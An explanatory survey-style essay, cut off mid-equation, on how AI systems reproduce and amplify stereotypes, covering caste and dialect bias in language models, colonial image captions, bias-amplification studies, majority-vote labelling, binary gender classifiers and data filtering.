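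Caste discrimination has forced many Dalits into cleaning sewers, so the first completion may be accurate and still harmful, like the search results for "nurse" that Noble studied. The answer about cleverness is inaccurate as well as harmful. Because the model has to fill in the blank, these tests show which associations it has learned but are weaker evidence of how often those associations appear in normal use.

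Three of the first ten images that OpenAI's video generator Sora produced for "a Dalit behaviour" showed animals, according to *why ai caste bias is more dangerous than you think*, a post on the forum LessWrong about the magazine's investigation. This recalls the gorilla tag, but ten images are too few to give a rate.

Academic audits come closer to ordinary use. In *How Deep Is Representational Bias in LLMs?*, Seth, Choudhary and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo write more than 7,200 stories about life events in India, such as weddings, and compared the characters with census data. Dominant castes and religions appeared far more often than their share of the population would predict. Asking for more diversity helped only a little, and inconsistently. The researchers infer that the stories are more skewed than the training text, which would be bias amplification, but they could not check because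 OpenAI has not published that text. *DECASTE*, by Vijayaraghavan, Vosoughi and colleagues, found caste stereotypes in several companies' models.

Colonial stereotypes appear in much the same way when a system describes photographs. From the 1870s, showmen in Europe and the United States exhibited colonised people to paying crowds in what historians call human zoos. In July 2024, Alenichev, Shaffer and colleagues gave 100 photographs of these shows to the image generator Midjourney and used its "describe" function, which turns a picture into text, to generate 20 captions for each photograph (*'We can see a savage'*, 2025). They coded the captions for five kinds of harm, and one caption could contain several.

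Researchers found cultural erasure in 54.5 per cent of captions and essentialism, the reduction of a culture to a few fixed traits, in 41.6 per cent. The captions presented people as exotic or violent outsiders in 28.4 per cent of cases, treated adults as children in 26.8 per cent, and dehumanised people in 11.1 per cent. One caption described Ota Benga, a Mbuti man whom exhibitors had put in a cage with monkeys, as a "very feral African boy". Others mentioned loincloths that nobody in the picture was wearing. A 1958 photograph from Brussels shows a Belgian crowd feeding a Congolese girl across a fence, and one caption presented the scene as inclusive.

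These examples are more convincing than the percentages, which depend on broad categories. The word "traditional" counts as essentialism, and a caption that calls people happy can count as infantilising them. The sample contains only human-zoo photographs, so we can't tell how often Midjourney would call Europeans of the same period happy or poor.

Some of the erasure is also hard to blame on the captions alone, because a photograph rarely shows that the people in it were kidnapped. Only 17 of the 100 photographs had a readable original caption, and Midjourney often misread those. Software that labels a group of people in unfamiliar dress a "wedding" is filling in missing information, though it could have described the picture without doing so. A caption that mentions a nonexistent loincloth is worse, because it contradicts the picture.

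Midjourney's filters had rejected another 34 photographs that the researchers tried, but allowed these captions. Alenichev and colleagues chose photographs that circulate widely online because Midjourney had plausibly trained on them. It is therefore reasonable to suspect that the model also learned the photographs' old framing, but nobody can confirm this without the training data.

### The dialect a person writes in

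*AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann et al., Nature, 2024) provides the strongest evidence about what sets off a stereotype. Hofmann and colleagues adapted a method from social psychology in which listeners hear the same person speak in two dialects and say what they think of each "speaker". They gave language models tweets in African American English and the same tweets in standard American English, then asked the models to describe the writer, using prompts that did not mention race.

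For each adjective *x*, such as "lazy", the researchers compared how probable the model found it after each version. If *aᵢ* is a tweet in African American English and *sᵢ* is its standard counterpart, the score over *n* pairs is:

$$q(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{p(x\mid a_i)}{p(x\mid s_i)}$$

A score above zero means the dialect makes the adjective more likely. For example, if a model gave "lazy" a probability of 2 per cent after a tweet in the dialect and 1 per cent after its standard version, that pair would add log 2, or about 0.69, to the sum.

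Adjectives such as "lazy", "dirty" and "stupid" scored high. Hofmann and colleagues found that these associations were more negative than any stereotypes of African Americans recorded in experiments with people. When asked directly about Black people, the models gave much more favourable answers.

The difference also affected the models' decisions. They matched writers of African American English with less prestigious jobs. In hypothetical criminal trials, they convicted these writers 68.7 per cent of the time, compared with 62.1 per cent for writers of standard English. They chose the death penalty over life imprisonment 27.7 per cent of the time for the first group and 22.8 per cent for the second. No court was using the models this way, so the results are evidence only of how a harmful portrayal could lead to an allocative harm.

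The two versions of each tweet have the same meaning, so the experiment shows that the dialect itself changed the models' answers, which is more than the other cases establish. It does not show which training text produced the association. Hofmann and colleagues also found that training on human preferences improved what models said openly about Black people but left the prejudice against the dialect in place. A developer who tested only for open racism would have thought the problem was getting better. The newest model tested was GPT-4, so the percentages may not hold for the models of 2026.

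*Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) reports that speech recognition also often makes more errors for speakers of African American English. It classes this as an allocative harm because these speakers get a worse service. Better recognition would address that harm, but a different remedy is needed when a chatbot interprets the dialect correctly and still rates the user less favourably.

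Language models can also remove the features that distinguish one variety of English from another. In *When AI Writes, Whose Voice Remains?* (2026), five models rewrote text from several World Englishes and removed 53.1 per cent of the features that marked where it came from. "Kindly do the needful" became "Please complete the task", and "Respected Sir" became "Hello". The models removed conventions like these, which convey politeness and tone, 71.5 per cent of the time, compared with 37.1 per cent for distinctive vocabulary. The paper attributes this to post-training. Whether it is a harm depends partly on the request, since somebody writing to an American company may want this change, while somebody who asked only for a spelling check loses their own way of writing.

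### Missing context, ignored context and stereotypes

These cases differ in the information available to the system. Some belong in more than one row because one system can fail in several ways.

| Context in the input | Cases |
|---|---|
| Absent | The sex of the animals; the travellers' circumstances; the coercion behind most human-zoo photographs |
| Present but ignored | The people in Alciné's photographs; the wording of World English texts; requests for more diverse Indian stories |
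| Present, and it set off a stereotype | African American English; caste names; "a Dalit behaviour"; the people in the human-zoo photographs whom captions dressed in loincloths |

The completion about the sewage cleaner is a harder case, because the prompt named only a job and GPT-5 supplied a caste based on a stereotype. The descriptions of African cities are uncertain too, because the city's name in the prompt may have triggered an old narrative about Africa, or the model may have had less to draw on about culture there.

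When context is absent, the system can ask for it or vary its answers, which would help with the bears and the travel advice but not in Alciné's case, because his photograph already contained everything the app needed. Where a detail triggers a stereotype, more context could make things worse, because telling a chatbot a user's caste or dialect would add another possible trigger.

The criticism of generalisation fits some of these cases much better than others. A model that recommends the same few European cities to most art lovers, or rewrites every letter in the same polite American English, seems to apply one representation to everyone. A model that rates writers less favourably for using African American English treats people differently, and it would do less harm if it gave the same answer regardless of dialect.

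## How training for the average overrides local context

Suppose a company trains a model to rate how polite a phrase is, from 0 to 10. Nine in ten people in the training data belong to a community where a certain phrase is perfectly polite, so their correct rating is 10. The rest belong to a community where it is an insult, so theirs is 0. The model is given the phrase but not the community, so it has to give everyone the same rating, *p*.

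If the company trains the model to minimise the average squared error, the quantity to make small is

$$0.9\,(10-p)^2+0.1\,p^2$$

This is smallest at *p* = 9, the mean of all the answers in the data. The squared error is then 1 for the larger community and 81 for the smaller one, although nobody in either community would have answered 9.

Collecting more data in the same proportions doesn't change the model's answer, because the mean is still 9 even with ten million ratings. The model also passes the usual test of generalisation, since its average error on new ratings from the same mix is no higher than in training. Collecting equal numbers of ratings from the two communities moves the answer to 5, which makes the squared error 25 for both, so the errors are equal but the rating is badly wrong for everyone. The error disappears only if the model is given the community it is rating for as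 an input.

| Prediction | Larger community's squared error | Smaller community's squared error | Average with shares of 90% and 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 10 |
| 9 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 5 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 10 or 0, depending on the community | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The textbook *Patterns, Predictions, and Actions* (Hardt and Recht, 2021) defines a model's risk as its expected loss over the whole population, and shows that we can find the best answer for each possible input separately. Once the input includes the community, the phrase becomes two different inputs, and each community can get its own best answer. Minimising an average therefore doesn't force a compromise by itself, and the compromise in the example comes from the missing information about the community.

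The choice of loss affects who gets the wrong answers. Hardt and Recht give the example of predicting the sex of an abalone, a sea snail, from the number of rings on its shell. If all mistakes count equally, the best rule is to guess the more common sex for that number of rings, which is male up to eight and female from nine. For the phrase, this rule always answers 10, so the smaller community always gets the wrong answer. The company could make mistakes about the smaller community count more. But once they count more than nine times as much as the others, the best answer becomes 0 and the larger community always gets the wrong one.

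Under the usual loss, a language model does best by giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the data, here 90 and 10 per cent. The model therefore keeps the smaller community's answer, but a member of that community who asks about the phrase still gets the wrong answer nine times in ten. If the model has mode collapse, it gives its most likely answer almost every time, so that member almost never gets the right one.

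### When a shared model widens a gap

Missing information can't explain the tag on Alciné's photograph, because the image given to the app showed who was in it. But a model has limited parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts) and limited examples. Groups share the parameters, so fitting one group can worsen the fit for another even when the model can tell them apart.

Researchers speak of bias amplification when a model's outputs show a larger disparity than its training data, or separate models for each group, would lead one to expect. Subramonian, Bell and colleagues (2024), in *An Effective Theory of Bias Amplification*, give a definition based on separate models. Write *R*₁(*f*) and *R*₂(*f*) for a model's expected error on group 1 and group 2. The developer can train one model on each group's data, *f*₁ and *f*₂, or a single model *f* on all of it. The expected difficulty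 disparity (EDD) is the gap between the separate models, the observed difficulty disparity (ODD) is the gap within the shared one, and the amplification (ADD) is their ratio:

$$\text{EDD}=|R_2(f_2)-R_1(f_1)|,\qquad \text{ODD}=|R_2(f)-R_1(f)|,\qquad \text{ADD}=\frac{\text{ODD}}{\text{EDD}}$$

Suppose the separate models err on 10 per cent of cases for group 1 and 12 per cent for group 2, while the shared model errs on 9 and 15 per cent. The expected disparity is 2 points and the observed disparity is 6, so the ratio of observed to expected is 3, and any ratio above 1 counts as amplification.

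The ratio can mislead if it is reported without the error rates. Shared error rates of 5 and 11 per cent would also give a ratio of 3, although both groups would be better off than with separate models. A shared error rate of 20 per cent for both groups would give 0, although both would be worse off. The ratio is undefined for the polite phrase, because separate models would make no errors and the denominator would be zero.

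Subramonian and colleagues derived formulas for these quantities in ridge regression, which is linear prediction with a penalty on large parameters. The penalty is a form of regularisation, meaning that it discourages the model from fitting its training data too closely. They also passed the data through a random transformation whose size they could vary, as a rough stand-in for the size of a neural network. Simulations closely matched the formulas.

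In these tests, a shared model could amplify bias even when the two groups were the same size and the data contained no misleading correlations. The groups still differed in how widely their inputs varied and in the rules that connected inputs to correct answers. Balancing a data set therefore doesn't guarantee that a shared model will treat the groups equally well.

With a heavy penalty or a short training time, the ratio stayed close to 1. As the penalty weakened or training went on, the ratio generally rose above 1 in models with more parameters than training examples and fell below 1 in smaller models. Subramonian and colleagues suggest there may be an optimal penalty or training time, which a developer could look for by measuring both overall error and amplification.

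Making the model bigger was not a reliable fix. Large models amplified bias most when the number of features, the measured properties of each example, was close to the number of examples. In some simulations, a minority's data also varied in extraneous features that were constant in the majority's data. In those simulations, the minority's error could level off above the majority's however many parameters the researchers added.

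These results apply to linear models with roughly bell-shaped data. The paper acknowledges that its stand-in for a neural network often can't learn even one of the simple non-linear units that real networks contain. So the results show that amplification can arise without bad intentions or unbalanced data, but a developer can't use them to decide how large to make a chatbot. They also cover error rates rather than how groups are portrayed, and a photo app could mislabel two groups equally often while giving insulting labels to only one.

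### When the group is easier to recognise than the answer

In *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022) tested neural networks on pictures. They randomly split the kinds of object in standard image collections into a positive and a negative class, and trained networks to tell the classes apart. They also created two artificial groups by inverting some of the pictures, as in a photographic negative. Inversion is unrelated to the object in a picture, but the researchers could make it a clue to the class by inverting, say, 20 per cent of the positive pictures and 80 per cent of the negative ones. A network amplified this bias if it classified more than 80 per cent of the inverted pictures as negative.

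The networks had nothing to amplify when the training data was unbiased, but they consistently amplified partial bias. Amplification was high in very small networks, lowest in mid-sized ones, and higher again in large ones. The researchers suggest that a small network relies on whatever is easiest to detect, in this case inversion, while a large one can detect both the object and the inversion and uses the inversion to become more confident.

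Very small and very large training sets produced less amplification than those in between. The regularisation penalty that gave the best accuracy was weaker than the one that gave the least amplification, so tuning only for accuracy would have left some extra bias.

Amplification was strongest early in training, when the networks did well on pictures that fitted the pattern and badly on the exceptions. It then declined as they learned to recognise the objects. Hall and colleagues suspected that the early amplification occurred because inversion was easier to recognise than the objects, so they trained networks to detect inversion instead, with the object serving as the group. These networks weakened the bias early in training. The researchers also overlaid two pictures, one determining the class and the other the group, and varied how visible each was. The networks weakened the bias when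 the group was hard to see and amplified it when the group was much easier to see than the class.

This result is useful for thinking about stereotypes because a person's dialect or surname is often easier to recognise than what the system is supposed to judge. For example, the tweets that Hofmann and colleagues gave to language models contained no evidence about a crime, but their dialect was obvious. It's plausible that the models used the dialect as a shortcut in the same way, although nobody has shown it.

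The experiments and the later theory disagree about training time. In the picture experiments, amplification was strongest early in training, whereas in the linear models short training kept the ratio near 1. The two studies measure different things (how often a model predicts a class, and how often it is wrong), so both may be right, but neither supports a general rule such as "train for longer". Hall and colleagues tested only two classes and two groups, in small networks, and say that the results may not carry over to language models.

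### Tests on larger models

A more recent experiment did use language models. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three openly available base models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, on American survey questions. They chose questions where the most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, or people with and without a college degree. They then varied the share of training answers from each group from 0 to 100 per cent in steps of ten.

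When the researchers tested the models on the original questions, which the models had seen only in other wordings, the models gave the majority group's answers more often than the training data did. The excess averaged 5.5 to 14.2 percentage points, depending on the model and the pair of groups. With an excess of 12 points, for example, a model trained on 70 per cent Democratic answers would give the Democratic answer 82 per cent of the time when its answer matched either party's.

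On questions not covered in training, the models still leaned towards the majority, but in eight of the nine combinations of model and groups the average lean was weaker than the imbalance in the data. The exaggeration also appeared when the researchers tested the models on the training examples themselves, so it didn't come from generalisation in the narrow sense of answering new questions.

The training method mattered more than the choice of model or groups. Exaggeration was strong after supervised fine-tuning, where a model imitates sample answers, and after direct preference optimisation, where it learns to favour a chosen answer over a rejected one. It was weakest when training ended with GRPO, which samples several answers and reinforces those with higher rewards. Letting the models reason in writing before answering brought their answers close to the proportions in the data.

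Balanced data did not always undo an existing preference. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on an even mix brought models back to roughly equal agreement with the two parties, but direct preference optimisation on the same mix left them close to where they had started. A model with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of answers from the opposing group to become balanced.

These models are small by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers represented each group by its most common answer, which can make similar groups look further apart than they are. Still, they knew exactly what was in the training answers, which is rare in studies of bias amplification in large models.

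Without such control, a study can easily find amplification that isn't there. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, compared Stable Diffusion's pictures of 62 occupations with pictures from its training data. They measured how much further the share of women was from 50 per cent in the generated pictures than in the training pictures. For engineers, women appeared in 25 per cent of the training pictures but only 10 per cent of the generated ones, an amplification of 15 points. The average across occupations was 12.57 points.

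The prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer", did not mention gender, but more than half of the training captions did. Caption writers are more likely to mention what is unusual. Captions identified 68 per cent of the female mechanics as female but only 30 per cent of the male mechanics as male. Among engineers whose captions didn't mention gender, only 10 per cent were women, the same share as in the generated pictures.

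| How the researchers matched captions and prompts | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Any caption that names the occupation | 12.57 |
| Only captions without words for gender | 8.66 |
| Only captions worded like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Training captions used as the prompts | 0.68 |

The same habit could help explain the wedding pictures. If people write "Hindu wedding" under one photograph and just "wedding" under another, a model that copies its data faithfully will learn that "wedding" alone means the second kind. That would also explain why Munk found more variety in the data than in the model's pictures. Seshadri and colleagues studied only gender and occupations, so applying their finding to weddings is a guess.

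*A Computational Audit of Demographic Association Encoding in ClinicalBERT Language Predictions* (2026) examined ClinicalBERT, a language model for medical notes. The audit found that 65.6 per cent of the model's statistically significant associations between patient groups and words contradicted those in the medical notes it was trained on. For Black patients the figure was 80 per cent. The audit concludes that the model mostly generated these biases instead of inheriting them. However, developers built ClinicalBERT on a model already trained on general text, so some of the associations may have come from that text.

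### Data, objective or too little generalisation

Many people in machine learning would blame the data for all of this. Birhane and colleagues list their slogan, "garbage in, garbage out", among the standard ways to deflect criticism from the research itself. Some good evidence supports the slogan. Stable Diffusion mostly reproduced the gender ratios in its captions once the comparison was fair. In an audit described by Hardt and Recht, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found that two standard face datasets contained mostly lighter-skinned people, and that commercial face-analysis software made the most mistakes with darker-skinned women.

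Attributing the harm to the training data fits Birhane's criticism of the data sets that institutions choose to gather. But this explanation counts against the stronger claim that using a single representation causes the harm, because the same model trained on different captions would presumably produce different images of engineers.

Others reply that data can't be the whole explanation. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) argues that models typically exaggerate the biases in their training data and acquire new ones, such as a preference for text written by language models over human writing. It calls cleaner data valuable but probably insufficient. Some of the exaggeration it cites could come from unfair comparisons like the first one with Stable Diffusion. The survey experiment is harder to dismiss, because the same balanced answers had different effects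 under different training methods.

The objective can also be wrong. A model learns to predict a target, such as whether a comment is labelled toxic. Hardt and Recht point out that if the target is badly chosen, more data only helps the model reproduce the flaw more exactly.

This evidence supports Birhane's criticism of averages that weight every example equally. But the evidence is not an argument against generalisation itself, because a company can change the weights, the penalty or the training method and still build one model for everybody.

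A different defence of generalisation is that a model which fails a minority hasn't generalised. On this view, the mistake is to measure generalisation by average error, when we should look at the group for which the model does worst:

$$R_{\text{worst}}(f)=\max_{g} R_g(f)$$

Here *g* runs over the groups. By this measure, the model that rates the phrase at 9 has an error of 81 instead of 9, so it does not generalise well. Software that mistakes East Asian people's smiles for blinks fails for the same reason. Much of Birhane's case then becomes a demand for better measurement, which developers can meet by reporting the worst group's error or by training models to reduce it directly.

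This defence doesn't remove the need for context. If the model has no information about which community a case comes from, the prediction that minimises the worst group's error is 5, which is wrong for both communities. Changing the measure can divide the error differently, but it can't supply that information. Somebody also has to list the groups, and a community that isn't on the list can't be identified as the worst off. Birhane's complaint that researchers rarely justify their choice of tests therefore applies to this measure too. A request such as "a wedding" may also have no single right answer from which to calculate an error.

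A shared model can help a group with poorer data, so valuing context doesn't always mean giving each community its own model. Subramonian and colleagues trained a network to sort handwritten digits they had coloured red or green at random. They deliberately mislabelled 5 per cent of the red digits and 25 per cent of the green ones. Separate models did much worse on green digits than on red, but a shared model did about equally well on both, because it could learn the shapes from the cleaner red examples. There were as many green digits as red, so this shows a benefit for a group with bad labels rather than for a small group. The paper also cites earlier theoretical work in which sharing tended to narrow the gap between groups of unequal size if the groups followed similar enough rules.

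Sharing ratings can help a small group when it has few ratings of its own and its views are close to the majority's. Suppose the two communities in the politeness example differ less, with right ratings of 6 for the larger and 5.5 for the smaller, and individual ratings typically vary by about 2 points around these values. The company has 100 ratings, ten of them from the smaller community. Averaging those ten alone gives an expected squared error of 0.40, because ten people are a noisy sample. Averaging all 100 lowers the smaller community's expected squared error to about 0.24, because the steadier estimate more than makes up for mixing in other people's opinions. With 10,000 ratings in the same shares, the smaller community's own average would have an expected squared error of only 0.004, while the shared average would still have one of about 0.20.

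## How labels, categories and filters fix one meaning before training

A small community's ratings often don't reach a model, so they can't influence it. Before training starts, a developer chooses the possible answers, decides which answer counts as correct for each example, and selects the examples to keep. Changing the loss function or model size later won't recover what these choices removed.

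### A classifier with two genders

Automatic gender recognition software guesses a person's gender from a photograph, usually from the face. *The Misgendering Machines* (Keyes, 2018) reviews 58 research papers from 1995 to 2017 that developed the technology or used it as a test case. Gender was treated as binary in 94.8 per cent of them, as unchangeable in 72.4 per cent, and as a matter of visible physical features in 60.3 per cent. In one paper, researchers looked at a face that their program had tagged as female and wrote that they "suspect it is a man in a wig". Keyes points out that they did not consider whether the person might be trans.

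Commercial products worked the same way. Scheuerman, Paul and Brubaker (2019), in *How Computers See Gender*, examined ten services that analyse faces or label images. Every gender classifier they found had two values, and when a service reported a probability for its chosen value, it never fell below 0.5. This follows from having two options. If the probability of "female" is *p*, the probability of "male" is 1 − *p*, and

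$$\max(p,\,1-p)\ \ge\ \tfrac{1}{2}$$

A score of 0.5 therefore means that the software rates "female" and "male" as equally good fits. Clarifai, one such service, scored a photograph of a young woman beside a statue 0.500002 for female and 0.49997 for male. A score of 0.99 means only that "female" fits much better than "male", because the software has no option for "neither".

Scheuerman and colleagues also collected 2,450 Instagram photographs, 350 for each of seven hashtags that people used to describe their own gender. The first four percentages below are averages over four commercial services, as reported in *Fairness through Feedback* (Quaresmini and Zanotti, 2025).

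| Hashtag | Correct answers (%) |
|---|---|
| #woman | 98.3 |
| #man | 97.6 |
| #transwoman | 87.3 |
| #transman | 70.5 |
| #nonbinary, #genderqueer, #agender | 0, because neither label could be right |

More varied training photographs might reduce the errors for trans men. They could not change the last row, which covers 1,050 photographs.

A test that uses the same two gender categories as the classifier will miss its errors on non-binary people. Keyes describes a study that checked a classifier against Twitter biographies by searching for words such as "husband" and "mom". The classifier's labels matched the biographies of 82 per cent of users with the female words and 86 per cent of those with the male words. The check had no non-binary category, so it could not count the misgendering of a non-binary person as an error.

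Some vendors have since changed their products. Google replaced the labels "man" and "woman" with "person" in its Cloud Vision service in February 2020, according to The Next Web's *Google drops gender labels from image recognition to reduce bias* (2020). Microsoft announced in June 2022 that it would retire gender, age and emotion from its general face-analysis service but kept them for accessibility products such as Seeing AI, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*.

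Amazon's Rekognition still predicts "male" or "female". AWS's *Gender*, a page of developer documentation, warns that the prediction is not designed to categorise anyone's gender identity and advises against using it for decisions that affect a person's rights or access to services. Another vendor, Hive, offers a third class that groups people whose gender the software can't determine with faces that aren't human. Hive's *Demographic Attributes* defines this class as "non-human face / indistinguishable gender".

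Adding a better-named category may not help much either. *A Large Scale Analysis of Gender Biases in Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2025) gave a labelling model the option "nonbinary" for people in AI-generated pictures, and the model used it for 332 of 5,675,715 figures, about one in 17,000. Image generators may rarely depict non-binary people, or the labelling model may rarely recognise them. The more basic difficulty is that a picture doesn't show how someone identifies. Researchers who audit data for bias have the same problem. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) labels "perceived binary gender" and acknowledges that this leaves out non-binary people.

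### Seven votes against three

Suppose a company asks ten annotators whether a phrase is offensive. Seven say yes. The three who say no belong to the community that uses the phrase as a friendly greeting. The company stores the majority label, "offensive", and discards the individual votes.

Telling the model which community it was rating for solved the problem in the politeness example, but it would not help here because the stored label is "offensive" for every community. If the company labels its test data the same way, a model that calls the phrase offensive will be scored as correct.

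Majority voting makes sense when annotators make independent mistakes. If each annotator is right 70 per cent of the time, a vote among 11 of them is right about 92 per cent of the time, and a larger panel is right more often. But the three annotators in the example were not mistaken. A larger panel with the same mix of people would produce the same label, while a panel with seven members of the community and three outsiders would produce the opposite label.

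The total of seven to three looks the same whether the dissent is careless or systematic. If any three of the ten annotators had been equally likely to dissent, the chance that the dissenters would be exactly the three community members would be 1 in 120. A company that kept the individual votes and knew who cast them could look for this pattern across many phrases.

Annotators often disagree. In *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026) studied HateXplain, a collection of 20,148 social media posts. Three annotators had marked each post as hate speech, offensive or normal, and they disagreed on 48.7 per cent of the training posts. The researchers trained a small language model, BERT, on the majority labels. Its overall accuracy was 69.1 per cent, but it matched the label on 80.1 per cent of the test posts where the annotators had been unanimous and only 57.9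 per cent of the others.

Many of the split votes were between "hate speech" and "offensive". When the model misclassified these posts, its confidence in the wrong answer averaged 0.71. Training on the split votes themselves, or on each annotator's answers separately, did not close the accuracy gap.

The annotators also highlighted the words that justified their labels. Among pairs who disagreed about whether a post was hateful or merely offensive, 58.2 per cent had more than half of their highlighted words in common. These pairs had apparently noticed many of the same words but judged them differently, so carelessness doesn't seem to explain the disagreements.

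The accuracy gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because the test also scores the model against the majority label. If the model's answer matches the outvoted annotator's, it counts as wrong, even if the annotator had a good reason. HateXplain contains no information about who the annotators were, so Muhumuza and colleagues can't tell whether the outvoted people tended to share a background, as the three in the example do.

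A smaller study did recruit annotators by community. In *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)*, Chance, Pattichis and colleagues (2026) asked 21 people from Black, LGBTQIA+ and women's communities to judge posts containing reclaimed slurs, which members of those communities use among themselves in friendship or pride. The annotators decided whether a moderation system should report each post if its author belonged to the community, and again if the author was an outsider.

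The researchers then compared the share of annotators who would report a post with its score from Perspective API, an automated tool for rating abusive comments. The average distance between the two was 0.22 when the annotators imagined an outsider and 0.30 when they imagined a member. For the n-word, the distances were 0.14 and 0.42, so the tool's scores were much closer to the judgements about outsiders. For the b-word, the scores were closer to the judgements about members, with a distance of 0.18 compared with 0.22 for outsiders.

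Members of the same community also disagreed with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, agreement averaged between 0.06 and 0.21, depending on the slur. Real communities are therefore unlikely to be as united as the three annotators in the example. A company that polled only community members and took a majority vote would still end up with a single label and discard some members' views. The 21 annotators came through networks for AI researchers, so they don't represent their communities, but their disagreement shows that members of the same community can choose different labels.

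### Which photographs and pages get in

A developer can also lose context by collecting examples from only some places. *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) tested six object-recognition systems, five of them commercial, on Dollar Street, a collection of photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. A system was correct on a photograph if any of its five best guesses matched the item's label.

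The systems were about 10 per cent less accurate on photographs from homes with a monthly income below $50, adjusted for local prices, than on those from homes above $3,500. They were also about 15 percentage points more accurate on photographs from the United States than on those from Somalia or Burkina Faso. When given a photograph of soap in a Nepalese home, all of the commercial systems suggested food.

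DeVries and colleagues suggest two causes. Popular image collections contain few pictures from Africa, India, China and South-East Asia, and their makers usually found the pictures by searching for English words. When the researchers searched the photo site Flickr for the same things in English and Hindi, the results looked different. They give weddings as an example of something that looks very different in India and America. A developer who searches only for "wedding" therefore narrows the word's meaning before training begins.

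Some of the measured gap may come from Dollar Street's own labels. In poorer homes, "refrigerator" can mean a pot that keeps food cool, and a system that correctly answers "pot" would be marked wrong. Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025) re-examined the collection in *Culture Affordance Atlas* and found that, on average across categories, 38.25 per cent of the labels did not match the object in the photograph. They used GPT-4o to find the mismatches, so the figure is an estimate.

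They also repeated the income comparison with CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches a picture. Its scores still rose with household income. They then replaced each object's name with a description of its function, such as "object that provides a place to sleep", which covers both a bed and a straw mat. This reduced the gap between richer and poorer homes in the share of correct pictures that CLIP retrieved, typically by 6 percentage points, but CLIP found fewer correct pictures overall. For example, describing a dishwasher as something that cleans dishes brought up pictures of cooking utensils.

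Better models have not removed the gap between income groups. *STAMP* (2026), a study of how to predict a model's performance on unfamiliar data, reports that stronger image models did better on Dollar Street for all income groups but improved more on images from higher-income homes.

A system that fails to recognise someone's soap gives that person a worse service. The failure also becomes a representational harm when the available categories treat the objects in richer homes as the only normal ones. Nwatu and colleagues searched seven widely used image collections for the 100 rarest objects in their new labels, such as the calabash, a gourd container. ImageNet, long a standard test of image recognition, had categories for eight of them. Thirty-four had no category in any of the seven collections, although some may appear under another name.

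Developers also remove material they have already collected. Google researchers built C4, a large collection of English web text for training language models, and dropped every page that contained a word from a list of obscene and other "bad" words. Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, found that this filter disproportionately removed text by and about minorities. Using software that estimates a text's dialect, they found that it removed 42 per cent of documents in African American English and 32 per cent of those in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with about 6 per cent of those in white-aligned English. If a filter removes what people write about their own lives, a larger share of the remaining text about them may come from outsiders.

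The leading companies do not publish their training text, so outsiders can't repeat this comparison for the chatbots of 2026. Replacing the word list with a trained classifier might not solve the problem. In the study of reclaimed slurs, Perspective API gave all 100 posts containing the n-word a score of at least 0.40. A developer who removed everything above 0.39 would lose all of them, including one that paraphrased a song by the rapper Noname.

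The evidence for images is more direct. Developers often use CLIP to remove pictures that match their captions poorly. CLIP's scores rise with household income, so such a filter would probably discard more pictures from poorer homes. *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025) compares models trained with and without this filter. In one comparison, filtering lowered the error on Western classification tasks from 20.4 to 19.5 per cent but raised it on Dollar Street from 61.0 to 67.1 per cent, so a developer who checked only the Western tasks would have kept the filter. (The figures only make sense as error rates, since 20 per cent would be a very poor accuracy for such models.)

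### When a simplification is harmless

Every category simplifies, and this can be harmless, as when a library shelves a novel under "fiction". Keyes responds to a similar defence of errors, that trans people are a small part of the population and every program makes some mistakes, by arguing that an error rate that falls disproportionately on one group is discrimination. Keyes adds that trans people are already treated as exceptions almost everywhere else. Even a mistake that seems trivial on its own therefore matters, because the same people keep encountering it.

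Whether a simplification is harmless seems to depend mostly on how the system uses it. A photo app that files a straw mat under "bed" helps its user find the picture, but an app that uses the same label to describe the room to a blind visitor misinforms them. In *Travelling ML Models Across Different Socio-Technical Contexts and Purposes*, Huyskes, Sapignoli and Primiero argue that developers should adapt a model whenever its setting or purpose changes. Developers also need to check a category that was harmless in one product when they reuse it in another.

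Using categories only for statistics avoids some of the harm, because it doesn't involve a decision about any one person. AWS suggests that its gender predictions are best suited to figures such as the percentage of women on a social media platform. But if 3 per cent of the platform's users were non-binary, the software would still report none, and a company that relied on the report might plan as if they did not exist.

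It also matters whether people can correct the result. Quaresmini and Zanotti observe that when one person misgenders another, the misgendered person can object and the speaker can reconsider. They propose that gender-recognition software should let users correct it too. This would help a trans man whom the software labels as a woman, because the right label is available. But a non-binary person can't correct the result if the only labels are "man" and "woman", so the developer would have to change the categories. Some people reject this kind of classification altogether, so no list would suit them. If software can ask people their gender, it may not need to guess.

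People can only correct a mistake they know about, and sometimes not even then. Keyes cites a proposal for billboards that would show car advertisements to men and dresses to women. A passer-by might work out how the billboard had classified them but would have no way to correct it. Majority labels and filters are even harder to contest. Anyone can read a vendor's list of categories and object to it, but usually only the developer has the individual votes needed to challenge a label or the sample of removed material needed to challenge a filter.

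## Why a generative model that knows the variety still gives one answer

Some models can produce far more variety than they usually show, so labels and filters can't explain every narrow output. Stable Diffusion, for example, drew Hindu weddings when Munk asked for them by name. In the extreme case, called mode collapse, a model gives its most likely answer (the "mode" of the distribution) nearly every time.

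A language model's calculations end in a list of scores, one for each possible next fragment of text. A program turns the scores into probabilities and draws a fragment at random. If *zᵢ* is the score of fragment *i*, its probability is

$$p_i=\frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

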